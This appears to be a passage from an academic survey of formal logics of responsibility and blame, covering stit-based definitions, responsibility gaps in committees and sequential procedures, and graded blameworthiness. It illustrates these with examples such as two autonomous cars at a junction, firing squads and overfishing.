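Suppose an engineer models the junction as an MDP for the westbound car, and the data suggest that the northbound car goes with probability 0.01. Going has an expected value of 8.9 and braking 6.04, so the best strategy is to go. The model would be the same if the northbound car always braked and a falling rock blocked the road one time in a hundred, with equally bad results. In the model, a crash in either case is the westbound car's act combined with bad luck. The model cannot express that the northbound car could have prevented the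 crash, or that the two cars brought it about together. It also contains no obligations for the northbound car or for the pair.

The problem affects safety checks as well as descriptions. Suppose a second engineer builds the same model for the northbound car, also with a probability of 0.01. Each check would show that the car ought to see to it that the probability of a crash is at most 0.01, and that its strategy does so. Both cars would pass their checks, but both would then go, and they would collide. Each check is correct for its own model, but each model relies on an estimate that the other car's strategy makes false.

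An MDP also drops the independence of agents. It gives each act its own probabilities, so the northbound car's chance of going can depend on what the westbound car does. If an engineer takes these probabilities from records of cars that run the same software, the model will treat the westbound car's braking as if it caused the northbound car to brake. Whether the model follows evidential or causal decision theory then depends on how the engineer collected the data.

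Earlier work kept more of the multi-agent structure. The third traffic rule includes an obligation of the whole group of cars, and the 2021 article combines one automaton per car into a single product, whose acts are the cars' joint acts. At the junction, with suitable weights, the checker would find the pair's obligation to see to it that exactly one car brakes, but not what either car ought to do. To find that, it would have to compare a car's acts separately under every combination of the other cars' acts. Stochastic games, which extend MDPs to several players, also represent each agent's choices separately, and some researchers use them to measure responsibility.

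The 2024 checker would give a wrong result for the pair's joint acts for another reason. Its tie-breaking rule would keep only one of the two best joint acts. If it kept the one where the westbound car brakes, it would report that the pair ought to see to it that the westbound car brakes. The pair has no such obligation, because the reverse arrangement is just as good. But if both cars ran the same checker on the same joint model, they would break the tie the same way, and following the mistaken report would give them a workable plan.

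## Defining responsibility for a joint outcome, 2010 to 2023

An agent can breach an obligation without causing harm, or take part in a disaster without breaching any obligation, so responsibility after the fact needs to be defined separately from obligation.

Streit (2023), in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, starts from three conditions that philosophers have traditionally placed on responsibility: the agent's act contributed to the outcome, the agent acted freely enough, and the agent had a suitable alternative that would have contributed less or nothing. He sets freedom aside because stit logic mainly represents acts and their alternatives, and compares three definitions of responsibility based on the other two conditions.

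### Three definitions

In the formulas below, □A means that A is settled, ◇A means that A is possible, and ¬A means that A is false. [a]A means that agent a sees to it that A, in Chellas's sense, and [all]A means that the acts of all the agents together guarantee A. ⟨others⟩A means that A is true on at least one history on which everyone except agent a acts as they actually do.

- *Active responsibility*, [a]A ∧ ¬□A: the agent's act guaranteed A, and A was avoidable.
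- *Open passive responsibility*, A ∧ ◇[a]¬A: A happened, and the agent had an act that would have prevented it whatever the others did.
- *Fixed passive responsibility*, A ∧ ⟨others⟩[all]¬A: A happened, and the agent had an act that would have prevented it given what the others did.

The labels "open" and "fixed" describe the other agents' acts; Streit numbers the two passive definitions instead. Active responsibility is the same as the deliberative operator. Streit traces the open passive definition to Bentzen's 2010 doctoral thesis, and Naumov and Tao (2023) also use it in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*. The fixed passive definition comes from Sergot's *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (2021). All three definitions also apply to groups, with a group in place of the agent.

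Naumov and Tao use an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern to show how active responsibility differs from open passive responsibility. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are passively responsible, since either could have saved the fish by not dumping, but neither is actively responsible. If it takes 80, only company A is responsible, in both senses. If it takes 50, both companies are actively responsible, since each guaranteed the deaths, but neither is passively responsible, since neither could have prevented them.

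Naumov and Tao also prove that one can define passive responsibility in terms of active responsibility, but not the reverse. If we leave knowledge aside, the definition uses Belnap and Perloff's idea of refraining. An agent is passively responsible for A, in the open sense, exactly when A happens and the agent has refrained from preventing it.

Streit holds that none of the three definitions implies another. Under the usual stit assumptions, however, open passive responsibility implies fixed passive responsibility. If an agent had an act that would have prevented A whatever the others did, then by the independence of agents, the agent could have performed it while the others acted as they actually did. Streit's counterexample violates independence because no history in it combines one agent's preventive act with the other agent's actual act. He takes no position on whether a logic of responsibility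 should require independence.

### A car, a vase and two shooters

Streit tests the definitions on three cases. In the first, a car stands in neutral on a hill. Alice and Bob can push it into a wall together, but neither is strong enough to do it alone. They both push, and the car crashes. The pair is responsible in all three senses, because their joint act guaranteed the crash and they could have left the car alone. Neither is actively responsible as an individual, but each is responsible in both passive senses, because either could have prevented the crash by not pushing.

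In the second case, adapted from Sergot, Alice and Bob can each carry a vase outside, where rain would ruin it. Alice carries it out, Bob does nothing, and it rains. Alice is not actively responsible, because it might not have rained. She is not passively responsible in the open sense, because if she had left the vase indoors, Bob might have carried it out. But given that Bob did nothing, she could have kept the vase safe, so she is passively responsible in the fixed sense. Bob is not responsible in that sense, because once Alice had carried the vase out, nothing he could do would have ruled out the damage.

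Sergot reached his definition after rejecting two simpler tests. The first is whether the vase would have been safe if Alice had acted differently. That was not guaranteed, because the outcome also depended on Bob. The second is whether the vase might have been safe if she had acted differently, which is too weak. Suppose only Bob carries the vase out. If Alice had carried it out with him, it might not have rained, so by this test she is responsible even though she never touched the vase.

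Streit's third case is also a problem for Sergot's definition. Someone makes Alice and Bob shoot an innocent person, but each can secretly load a blank. Blanks are harmless, one bullet may or may not kill, and two bullets certainly will. Both load bullets, and the victim dies. Alice did not guarantee the death, because Bob might have loaded a blank and the victim might then have survived. She also could not have prevented it, even with Bob's choice held fixed, because his bullet alone might have killed the victim. The same is true of Bob.

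| Case | Active | Open passive | Fixed passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: both push | neither alone | each | each |
| Vase: Alice carries it out, and it rains | neither | neither alone | Alice |
| Shooters: both load bullets | neither alone | neither alone | neither alone |

Most people would hold both shooters responsible as individuals.

### Making the outcome less likely

Streit's diagnosis is that one idea lies behind all these judgements: an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had an act that would have made the outcome less likely. He gives each possible world, which here corresponds to a history, a positive weight. The probability of A given an act is then the share of that act's total weight that falls on histories where A is true. This allows two probabilistic definitions:

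- *Open probabilistic responsibility:* A happened, and the agent had another act given which A was less likely, with the others' acts left open.
- *Fixed probabilistic responsibility:* A happened, and the agent had another act given which A was less likely, with the others' acts held fixed.

The non-probabilistic definitions are the limiting cases in which one of the two probabilities being compared is 1 or 0:

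| | What the agent did made A certain | The alternative would have made A impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Others' acts left open | active responsibility | open passive responsibility |
| Others' acts held fixed | fixed active responsibility | fixed passive responsibility |

Streit proves that each of the three original definitions implies the probabilistic definition in its row for any positive weights. He also proves that each probabilistic definition, at the relevant limit, implies the original definition in its row.

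The remaining cell of the table contains a definition that, to his knowledge, nobody had proposed. An agent has fixed active responsibility for A if all the agents' acts together guaranteed A, and the agent had an alternative that, combined with the others' actual acts, would not have guaranteed it. This gives the expected result for the shooters, because Alice's bullet and Bob's together made the death certain, while a blank from Alice would have left the victim a chance. But it gives the wrong result for the vase, because carrying it outside did not make rain certain.

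The vase case had seemed to favour Sergot's definition over Naumov and Tao's. Streit argues that it does not, because Alice is responsible under both probabilistic definitions. Suppose that rain and Bob's carrying the vase out each have probability 0.5, independently. If Alice carries the vase out, the chance of damage is 0.5. If she leaves it indoors, the chance is 0.25 with Bob's act left open and 0 given that he does nothing. Streit calls it almost an accident that a definition without probabilities handles this case when the others' acts are fixed but not when they are open. He concludes that trading counterexamples cannot settle which definition is right. The others' acts are better held fixed when the agent knows what the others will do, and left open otherwise.

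Regan's two-button example illustrates this choice. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and the outcome is worth nothing if exactly one of them pushes. Suppose that Poof pushes only one time in ten, that Whiff knows this and does not push, and that this time Poof pushes. Whiff is responsible in the fixed sense because, given Poof's act, he could have avoided the bad result by pushing. He is not responsible in the open sense because, with Poof's act left open, the chance of the bad result was 0.1, and pushing would have raised it to 0.9. Blaming him would be harsh, since not pushing was the sensible choice.

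Streit's claim that any positive weights give the right verdict on the vase holds for the open definition only if Alice's act is not evidence about the weather. Suppose she usually takes the vase out on fine days, so that the chance of rain is 0.1 when she does and 0.6 when she doesn't. If Bob carries it out half the time, the chance of damage is 0.1 if she takes it out and 0.3 if she leaves it. In this case, another instance of Newcomb's problem, the formula implies that she had no safer alternative to taking the vase out, although leaving it indoors could only have protected it.

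Probabilities may also be less necessary than Streit suggests. Under a further definition of Sergot's, an agent is responsible for A if A happened and the agent deliberately saw to it that A was possible given everyone's acts. By loading a bullet, Alice ensured that the victim might die whatever Bob did, and this was avoidable because two blanks would have been harmless. Alice and Bob are therefore each responsible. Sergot applies the definition to a squad of eight whose shots might each have missed a vital organ but all happened to be fatal. Only the eight together are passively responsible in the fixed sense, but each shooter alone is responsible for having made the death possible.

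### The crash on a dry road and on ice

Suppose both cars at the junction go and collide. On a dry road, where brakes always work, this case has the same structure as the car on the hill. Neither car is actively responsible on its own, but the pair is. Each car is passively responsible in both the open and the fixed sense.

Now suppose that the road is icy and that a braking car slides into the junction one time in ten, independently of the other car. The probability of a crash is then 1 if both cars go, 0.1 if one brakes, and 0.01 if both brake. Neither car can rule out a crash, even with the other car's act held fixed, so neither is passively responsible in either sense. The pair is no longer passively responsible either, because a crash is possible even if both brake. It is still actively responsible, because a crash is certain if both go.

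| Is each car responsible for the crash? | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | no | no |
| Open passive responsibility | yes | no |
| Fixed passive responsibility | yes | no |
| Open probabilistic responsibility | yes | yes |
| Fixed probabilistic responsibility | yes | yes |

When the road is icy, the probabilistic verdicts do not depend on a precise estimate of what the other car will do. Braking reduces the chance of a crash from 1 to 0.1 if the other car goes, and from 0.1 to 0.01 if it brakes. Braking therefore cuts the risk to a tenth however likely the other car is to go, provided that this likelihood does not depend on what the first car does. Sergot's further definition does not help here, because a crash was possible whatever the cars did.

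The probabilistic definitions have the opposite weakness, since being able to reduce the risk even slightly is enough to make an agent responsible. Under these definitions, a pedestrian who could have waved at the drivers, with one chance in a thousand of being noticed, is responsible for the crash. A yes-or-no definition cannot distinguish her from the drivers, which is one reason to measure responsibility in degrees.

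Another option is to keep the passive definitions but change the outcome A to "the risk of a crash, given what both cars do, is above 10 per cent". This was true when both cars went, and either car could have made it false by braking, whatever the other did. Each is therefore passively responsible for the excessive risk, even on ice. Someone has to choose the threshold, but road authorities make similar choices when they set speed limits.

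The fixed passive verdict depends on how the modeller represents chance. Naumov and Tao mention that one can add an extra agent, whom they call Goddess, to make the choices otherwise left to chance. Adding her does not affect open passive responsibility, because an agent must be able to prevent the outcome whatever Goddess does. But if she counts among the "others" whose acts we hold fixed, the fixed passive verdict depends on whether she made the ice slippery enough for a braking car to slide. If she did not, the car could have prevented the crash and is responsible after all.

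Every verdict so far also assumes that the agents choose independently. Sergot describes someone on a high building who may jump, and an onlooker who may scream, but only if the other person jumps. No history contains a scream without a jump, so screaming "guarantees" the death, and the onlooker counts as actively responsible for it. If the scream startles the other person into jumping, the possible combinations are the same and the verdict is reasonable. The model records which acts occur together, but not which one causes the other. A model of cars that react to each other's movements would have to include which car moved first.

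### What the agent knew

A driver may have been able to prevent a crash without knowing how. Naumov and Tao therefore require knowledge for both active and passive responsibility. An actively responsible agent must know, as it acts, that its act makes the outcome unavoidable, while a passively responsible one must have known beforehand which act would have prevented the outcome.

Naumov and Tao apply this to executions by shooting. A single executioner is both actively and passively responsible. If a whole squad fires live rounds, each member is actively responsible, because each knows that the shot will kill, but not passively responsible, because the others would have killed the prisoner anyway. In some squads, one or more members receive blanks at random, and nobody knows who has one. No member then knows that their own shot will make the death unavoidable, or knows a way to prevent it,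 so none is individually responsible in either sense. But under the United States army rules they quote, at most three of the eight rifles contain blanks, so each member has at least a five in eight chance of firing a live round. This risk does not make any member responsible, because the definitions require certain knowledge.

Broersen's *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (2009; journal publication 2011) starts from five levels of mens rea, or guilty mind, in American criminal law. An offender may act purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, or be strictly liable, in which case the state of mind is irrelevant. Each level allows fewer excuses than the one before. "I meant no harm" excuses someone from an offence that requires purpose, but not from one that requires only knowledge. "I wasn't sure it would happen" is no excuse for recklessness, and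 "I didn't realise" is no excuse for negligence.

Broersen represents these levels as kinds of obligation that differ in what counts as a violation. He leaves out purpose because his logic does not cover intentions, and he treats negligence like strict liability because what the particular agent knew is irrelevant to both. The table shows how his main conditions apply to a driver who ought to see to it that there is no crash (A). "K" means that the driver knows. The first driver goes, knowing that the crossing road is open. The second goes without knowing whether it is open, and it is. The third brakes without knowing whether the brakes work, and they do.

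| Kind of obligation | Condition for a violation | Goes, knows road is open | Goes, unsure if road is open | Brakes, unsure of brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | ¬[a]A: does not guarantee safety | yes | yes | no |
| Recklessness | ¬K[a]A: does not know that it guarantees safety | yes | yes | yes |
| Between recklessness and knowledge | K¬[a]A: knows that it does not guarantee safety | yes | no | no |
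| Knowledge | K[a]¬A: knows that it guarantees a crash | no | no | no |

Broersen intends strict liability to be the most demanding level, but the last column shows that his obligation to avoid recklessness demands more. Anyone who fails to guarantee safety also fails to know that they guarantee it, so every violation of the strict obligation also violates the one against recklessness. The careful driver with untested brakes violates only the obligation against recklessness.

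The logic also assumes that agents always know what they do not know, so it cannot represent a risk that has never occurred to someone. Broersen imagines a train passenger who unknowingly carries a deadly disease and infects a neighbouring passenger. He thinks the carrier has committed no guilty act, but under the logic the carrier violates the obligation against recklessness by not knowing that sitting there was safe.

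None of these conditions requires the driver to know the law. Broersen adds variants that treat ignorance of the law as an excuse, so that breaking the rule is a violation only if the driver knows that doing so is a violation.

### Luck

A driver who crosses safely only because the other car brakes still violates Broersen's strict obligation, since the driver did not guarantee safety. This raises the problem of moral luck, which is whether a lucky result can make an agent less blameworthy.

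Broersen later gives the example of a man who drinks ten beers and drives home carefully, knowing that he is taking a risk. His blood alcohol is 0.15 per cent. In one version, the police stop him after a kilometre and fine him 300 euros. In the other, he hits and kills someone after a kilometre, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. If the killing makes him morally worse, his moral responsibility depends on something outside his control.

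Broersen answers that the luck is legal, not moral, and defines two kinds of prohibition to separate them. A moral prohibition depends on the agent's own estimate of the risk. In his model, the man gives himself a 0.1 chance of hitting someone. If morality forbids taking that risk, he violates the prohibition as soon as he chooses to drive, even if he gets home without incident. He violates a legal prohibition only if the harm occurs.

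Broersen then shortens the legal formula so that it covers only choices that are certain to cause the harm. He presents the two versions as equivalent, but they differ here because the man was never certain to hit anyone. Under the shorter formula, the man would break no law even if he killed someone, while the longer one gives the verdict Broersen wants.

Broersen offers two explanations of why the law depends on outcomes. First, courts cannot be certain that two drivers took the same risk, so a worse result will always raise the suspicion that the driver took a greater risk. Second, the law aims to regulate society as a whole, which sometimes makes it less fair to individuals. The explanation is plausible, but the formulas do not prove that moral luck is an illusion, since the moral prohibition ignores outcomes by definition. Broersen also accepts the philosopher Thomas Nagel's point that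 anyone who denies luck in results still has to deal with luck in character and intention.

Streit's definitions apply only to outcomes that have happened, so a drunk driver who gets home safely is not responsible for a death. We can still criticise him for the risk he took.

### Causal, informational and motivational responsibility

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add the intentions that the logic of guilty minds lacked. They represent an agent's intentions as sets of situations it aims at, and require any two non-empty sets to overlap so that its intentions are consistent. They then distinguish three categories of responsibility, each with an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions:

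| | Active form | Passive form |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | the agent saw to it that A | A happened, and the agent did not prevent it |
| Informational | the agent knowingly saw to it that A | A happened, and the agent knowingly refrained from preventing it |
| Motivational | the agent intentionally saw to it that A | A happened, and the agent intentionally refrained from preventing it |

The passive causal form is far too broad. Nobody prevents what actually happens, so every agent would be causally responsible for the snow at the junction. In his 2023 thesis, Ramírez Abarca therefore requires that the agent could have prevented A and, for informational and motivational responsibility, could have done so knowingly. He also makes knowledge part of motivational responsibility. With these changes, passive causal responsibility is the same as open passive responsibility.

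Ramírez Abarca applies the same requirement to the active forms, which makes them stricter than Streit's active responsibility. A member of a firing squad whose shot is certain to kill guarantees the prisoner's death, but cannot prevent it if the others may fire. Under the 2023 definition, this member is not responsible in any category. Ramírez Abarca calls his approach lenient towards blameworthy agents and notes that the logic could also include weaker conditions.

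### How blame and excuse depend on obligation

An agent who is responsible in these senses can deserve praise, blame or neither. Ramírez Abarca decides which by comparing what the agent did with what it ought to have done. If the agent ought to have seen to it that A, it deserves praise for doing so and blame for failing to. The amount of blame depends on how many of the three categories apply.

Ramírez Abarca's main example is a driver who approaches a crossing where an officer holds up a stop sign for a group of schoolchildren. The driver ought to stop, both objectively and subjectively, but drives on. If the driver does so knowingly and intentionally, all three categories apply and the blame is highest. In another version, a terrorist in the car threatens to shoot the driver's family. Ramírez Abarca describes this driver as going on knowingly but not intentionally, and assigns less blame.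 In a third version, a hacker has swapped the functions of the brake and the accelerator. The driver presses what should be the brake, so only causal responsibility remains and the blame is lowest.

The version with the terrorist fits the scheme badly because the driver does seem to intend to keep going, as a means of saving the family. A better excuse is that the threat changed what the driver ought to do, or at least created a conflicting duty. In the version with the hacked car, the driver has a subjective obligation to stop only if the driver can knowingly stop, so Ramírez Abarca has to assume that the driver could have used the handbrake.

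For the same degree of involvement, blame also depends on which obligations the agent breached. It is highest if the agent breached both an objective and a subjective obligation, lower if the agent breached only a subjective one, and lower again if the agent breached only an objective one. Subjective obligations count for more because an agent always knows that it has them. The rescuers in the miners' puzzle who block neither shaft breach only an objective obligation, which partly excuses them for the one death. The 2022 paper also includes belief-based obligations, so it can take into account that the anaesthetist did what she ought to have done given her beliefs.

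The scheme does not rank every pair of cases. Suppose Nikolai can win 10 roubles for certain by declining a bet, but he thinks this cowardly, so he bets and loses. He intentionally refrained from making sure of the money, so he is motivationally responsible in the passive form. Now suppose he means to decline, but someone forces him to leave the table. He knowingly, but not intentionally, guaranteed that he would win nothing, so he is informationally responsible in the active form. Ramírez Abarca does not decide in which case Nikolai is more to blame, though most people would surely excuse him for leaving when he was forced to.

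Whether the drivers at the junction are to blame depends on which kind of obligation we use. Suppose the road is dry, both cars go, and they collide. Each driver knew that braking would have ruled out a crash and that going did not, so each is causally and informationally responsible in the passive form. But with the original values, neither had an objective or a subjective obligation to brake, so neither deserves blame. Belief-based obligations can differ between the drivers. A driver who thought the other car had a 20 per cent chance of going ought to have braked, and is to blame for knowingly failing to prevent the crash. A driver who thought the chance was 1 per cent did what the expected values required, and has an excuse if that estimate was reasonable.

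In this logic, a driver on ice is not to blame for the crash, even if the driver was 90 per cent sure that the other car would go. The driver could not have guaranteed safety, and so had no obligation to guarantee it. But the driver could have kept the risk of a crash to 10 per cent by braking, which still has by far the higher expected value. If the obligation concerns the risk instead of the crash, the driver has knowingly breached it.

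## Responsibility gaps and degrees of responsibility, 2011 to 2026

When two cars crash on a dry road, each is passively responsible because either could have prevented the crash. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this diffusion of responsibility, in which several agents are responsible at once and each can blame the others. A responsibility gap occurs when nobody is responsible for the outcome. For example, if two shooters both load bullets that might not have killed, neither is responsible under any of the three basic definitions.

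### A pay cut that no voter supported

Much of the debate about gaps concerns committees. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which three employees vote on a pay cut that would fund a safety measure. The cut goes ahead if a majority accepts each of three claims:

| | The danger is serious | The measure would work | The loss is bearable | Own view of the cut |
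|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | no | yes | against |
| Eli | no | yes | yes | against |
| Fay | yes | yes | no | against |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | the cut goes ahead |

Each employee rejects one claim and so opposes the cut, but every claim passes by two votes to one. Pettit concluded that a group can be responsible for a decision when none of its members is.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought such conclusions were premature. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if he or she is a competent agent, contributed to it according to the NESS test, and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. A gap therefore arises only if everyone involved fails at least one of these conditions.

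The three employees are competent, and each contributed, because the three ballots together guaranteed the cut and no two of them would have. The remaining condition is that each had an opportunity to avoid contributing. Dana could have stopped the cut by voting that the danger was not serious, since Eli had already voted that way, but she believed it was serious. In 2011 Braham and van Hees argued that the procedure leaves no responsibility gap if an untruthful vote counts as an acceptable option. If the employees have a duty to vote honestly, each had only one acceptable ballot, and there is a gap.

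Duijf and Van De Putte later confirmed that this procedure has no gap if members may vote untruthfully, but showed that other procedures based on several criteria can still have gaps. They proved that gaps cannot arise if the rule is monotonic, as the rule for the pay cut is. A rule is monotonic if accepting more of the claims never turns a yes into a no.

Closing the gap creates another problem, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation: different people are responsible for different parts of the decision. Here, Dana and Fay carried the vote on the danger, Eli and Fay the vote on the measure, and Dana and Eli the vote on the loss. Jiang and Naumov report a theorem that, in this kind of voting, only a dictatorship avoids both gaps and fragmentation.

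Hein Duijf replied in 2018 that the existence of gaps also depends on how the members reason. Duijf argued that no gap can arise in a competitive setting, where each member asks "What should I do?" In a cooperative setting, each member asks "What should we do?" and then carries out a part of the answer. Whether a gap can arise there depends on whether the group's uncertainty is about the world or about which plan its members will follow. The example of the two cars at the junction involves the second kind of uncertainty, because two plans are equally good.

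### The prisoner, the Board and the Governor

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi 2024) studies agents who move in turn and see one another's moves, unlike the committee members, who vote at the same time. Its main example is Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. When he petitioned for clemency in 2014, the state's rules required a Board to recommend his release before the Governor could grant or refuse it.

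If the Board and the Governor had decided simultaneously, neither could have guaranteed Beach's release, so neither would have been passively responsible (in the open sense) for keeping him in prison. When they decide in turn, Shi counts an agent as passively responsible if it could have guaranteed a different result at some point in the actual course of events. If the Board recommends release and the Governor then refuses, the Governor is passively responsible, because he could have guaranteed release by agreeing. If the Governor had decided first and refused, he would not have been passively responsible, because the Board could still have blocked the release even if he had agreed.

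Active responsibility is harder to extend to a sequence of moves. Belnap and Perloff's achievement operator picks out the agent whose choice removed the last chance of a different result. A doctor who leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and then gives a certain cure on the seventh secures the recovery in this sense, but deserves little credit because the patient could have died at any time that week. Another option is to look at the agents' plans. Shi objects that nobody can observe what the Governor would have done if the Board had recommended release, and that blaming him for an unexecuted plan would mean punishing him for a thought.

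Shi therefore calls an agent responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and took the step that made the outcome certain. This gives the following verdicts for the Montana procedure:

| What happens | Passively responsible for the result | Actively responsible for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Board denies; Beach stays in prison | nobody | Board |
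| Board recommends, Governor refuses; Beach stays in prison | Governor | Governor |
| Board recommends, Governor grants; Beach goes free | Board and Governor | nobody |

Every row has at least one responsible agent, and Shi proves that this holds for any avoidable outcome when two agents move in turn. Suppose the outcome is A, and the Board took the step that made A certain. If the Board is not actively responsible, then at some point on the path it could not guarantee A. Because there are only two agents and both see all the moves, the Governor could have guaranteed not-A from that point, so he is passively responsible.

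The proof fails when there is a third agent, as there was in Beach's case after December 2014, when legislators introduced a bill to let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. Suppose the Legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then denied the petition. Nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The Legislature could not have guaranteed his release, because the Governor might have refused it. The Board would have taken the decisive step, but at the start it lacked the power to keep Beach in prison, because the Legislature could have bypassed it by passing the bill.

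This verdict on the Board is hard to accept. The Board would make the same decision with the same effect as in the two-agent version, and it would escape responsibility only because another body had earlier declined to take away its power. Dropping the requirement that the ability exist from the start would avoid this verdict, but the negligent doctor would then get full credit for the cure.

Shi responds by asking who is responsible for the gap. The Legislature is, because if it had passed the bill, the Governor would have been responsible for whatever happened next. The Board is too, because it could have passed the decision on to him. If nobody is responsible for a gap, there is a second-order gap, and so on. Shi proves that in a game with *n* possible outcomes, there are no gaps of order *n* − 1 or higher, because each step up leaves at least one fewer outcome with a gap.

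The theorem guarantees that someone is responsible at some level, but the level may be high. It is natural to blame a manager who assigned tasks so badly that nobody was accountable, but much less clear what to say to someone responsible only for a fifth-order gap. In Beach's case, the Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.

### Procedures with exactly one responsible agent

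The designer of a procedure can try to rule out responsibility gaps in advance. Jiang and Naumov consider procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier acts. Their combined acts must satisfy some rule, and an agent is responsible for a violation if it could have ensured compliance whatever the later agents did.

In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires each team to present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently and turn up in three different colours, there is a gap, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. The order of choice makes a difference:

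- *Ann, Bob, Charles:* Bob and Charles could each have matched Ann, so both are responsible. The order closes the gap but creates diffusion.
- *Bob, Charles, Ann:* neither man can guarantee a match, but Ann can always match one of them. She alone is responsible.

The same method works at the junction if the road is dry and the rule requires exactly one car to brake. When the cars choose simultaneously, neither can guarantee that exactly one brakes, so any violation leaves a responsibility gap. If the northbound car sees what the westbound car does before it chooses, it can always do the opposite, so it alone is responsible for a violation.

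Ordering the moves does not always remove a responsibility gap or diffusion. If clemency requires two approvals, there is a gap in either order, since whoever refuses first could not have guaranteed release. An order also cannot remove diffusion that already exists when the agents act simultaneously, because any act that guarantees compliance when they act simultaneously still guarantees it when they act in turn. For example, if the rule is only that the cars must not crash, both are responsible for a crash in any order.

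Jiang and Naumov's theorems concern how hard it is to test a procedure for these faults. A question belongs to the class Π2 if it has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where the rest is quick to check, and to Π3 if it needs a further "for every z". A question is complete for a class if it is at least as hard as every other question in the class. They prove that:

1. deciding whether a procedure is free of diffusion is Π2-complete;
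2. deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π3-complete;
3. deciding whether it is free of both is Π2-complete.

A procedure has no gap if, for every combination of acts that breaks the rule, there is an agent with an alternative that makes the rule hold for every choice by the later agents. Testing for gaps therefore involves three layers of quantifiers. Surprisingly, testing for both faults is easier than testing for gaps alone, because procedures without either fault have a simple structure. Once an agent has an act that secures compliance, it will be responsible for any violation that follows. To prevent diffusion, no later agent may be responsible as well, and the proof shows that this requires the earlier agent's choice to determine whether the rule holds, whatever it chooses.

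So in every run of such a procedure, one agent alone decides whether the group keeps the rule. Agents who act earlier can influence who that agent is, or which acts would comply, but they cannot share the decision. Jiang and Naumov stress that many different procedures avoid both faults. But a designer who insists on exactly one responsible agent has to give up joint control of that decision, which may defeat the purpose of a committee or a second signature.

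An efficient general test for any of the three properties would exist only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers cannot rely on trying out procedures until one passes. But the result concerns procedures written as compact logical formulas. Given the whole tree of moves, a program can check for gaps in time polynomial in the tree's size. Twenty agents with two options each produce about a million combinations, which is manageable, so the theorems matter mainly for large systems.

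Passing both tests also does not ensure that the right agent is responsible. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to stop in time. The uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, so he is the only responsible agent, even though he was trying to obey the law. The procedure therefore has neither a gap nor diffusion. A model that started earlier, when the lorry driver chose how closely to follow, would give a more plausible result.

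### Blameworthiness as a matter of degree

When several agents are responsible, one can still ask how much blame each deserves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure this using two quantities, the difference the agent could have expected to make and the cost of making it:

1. *Difference:* for each alternative act, subtract the probability of the bad outcome given that alternative from its probability given the actual act. If the result is negative, count it as 0.
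2. *Mitigation:* multiply the difference by (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N, where N is a number larger than the cost of any act. If the alternative costs no more than the actual act, there is no reduction.
3. *Degree of blameworthiness:* take the highest result over all the alternatives.

A larger N gives less weight to cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the difference is 1, but with a suitable N the cost reduces his blameworthiness almost to 0.

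Suppose a driver goes at the dry junction, braking would have cost 4 units more than going, and N is 100. The driver's degree is 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.192 if the driver gave the other car a 20 per cent chance of going, and 0.96 if the driver was certain it would go. The pedestrian who might have waved at the drivers has a much lower degree, at most 0.001 if she had one chance in a thousand of being noticed.

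Degrees of blame apply to particular outcomes. In one example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would reduce the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2 but would not help the other five. If pulling the lever has no downside, an agent who does nothing is to blame to degree 0.8 for the sixth person's death and to degree 0 for the other deaths.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes judge agents by the probabilities they should have had, rather than the ones they did have. Examples are a driver who sincerely thinks the risk is low after several beers, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without having read the warning about patients with heart conditions. This avoids a weakness of the belief-based ought, which excused recklessness, but someone else must decide what the agent should have believed.

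The measure fails for large groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Each expects many others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die. One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. If each of those 99 independently overfishes with probability one half, the chance of this is about 3 in 10¹⁸. Every fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is therefore practically zero, although together they killed the fish, so the responsibility gap reappears even when blameworthiness is measured in degrees.

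### Dividing a group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern start from the group instead. They compare the probability of the bad outcome as things stood with its probability if the group had coordinated, for example by installing sensors or fining people who overfish. They then reduce the difference according to how burdensome coordination would have been, using the same formula as for individuals. The group's degree is close to 0 if the fishermen had no common language and could hardly have coordinated, and close to 1 if coordination would have been easy and effective.

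To divide this total among the members, they impose three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole group's degree, and renaming the agents must not change the shares. If an agent contributes at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large as in the second. A theorem from 1985 shows that only the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, meets all three conditions. It gives each agent the amount that agent adds to the total on joining the group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. If the fishermen are all alike and the group's degree is 1, each gets 0.01.

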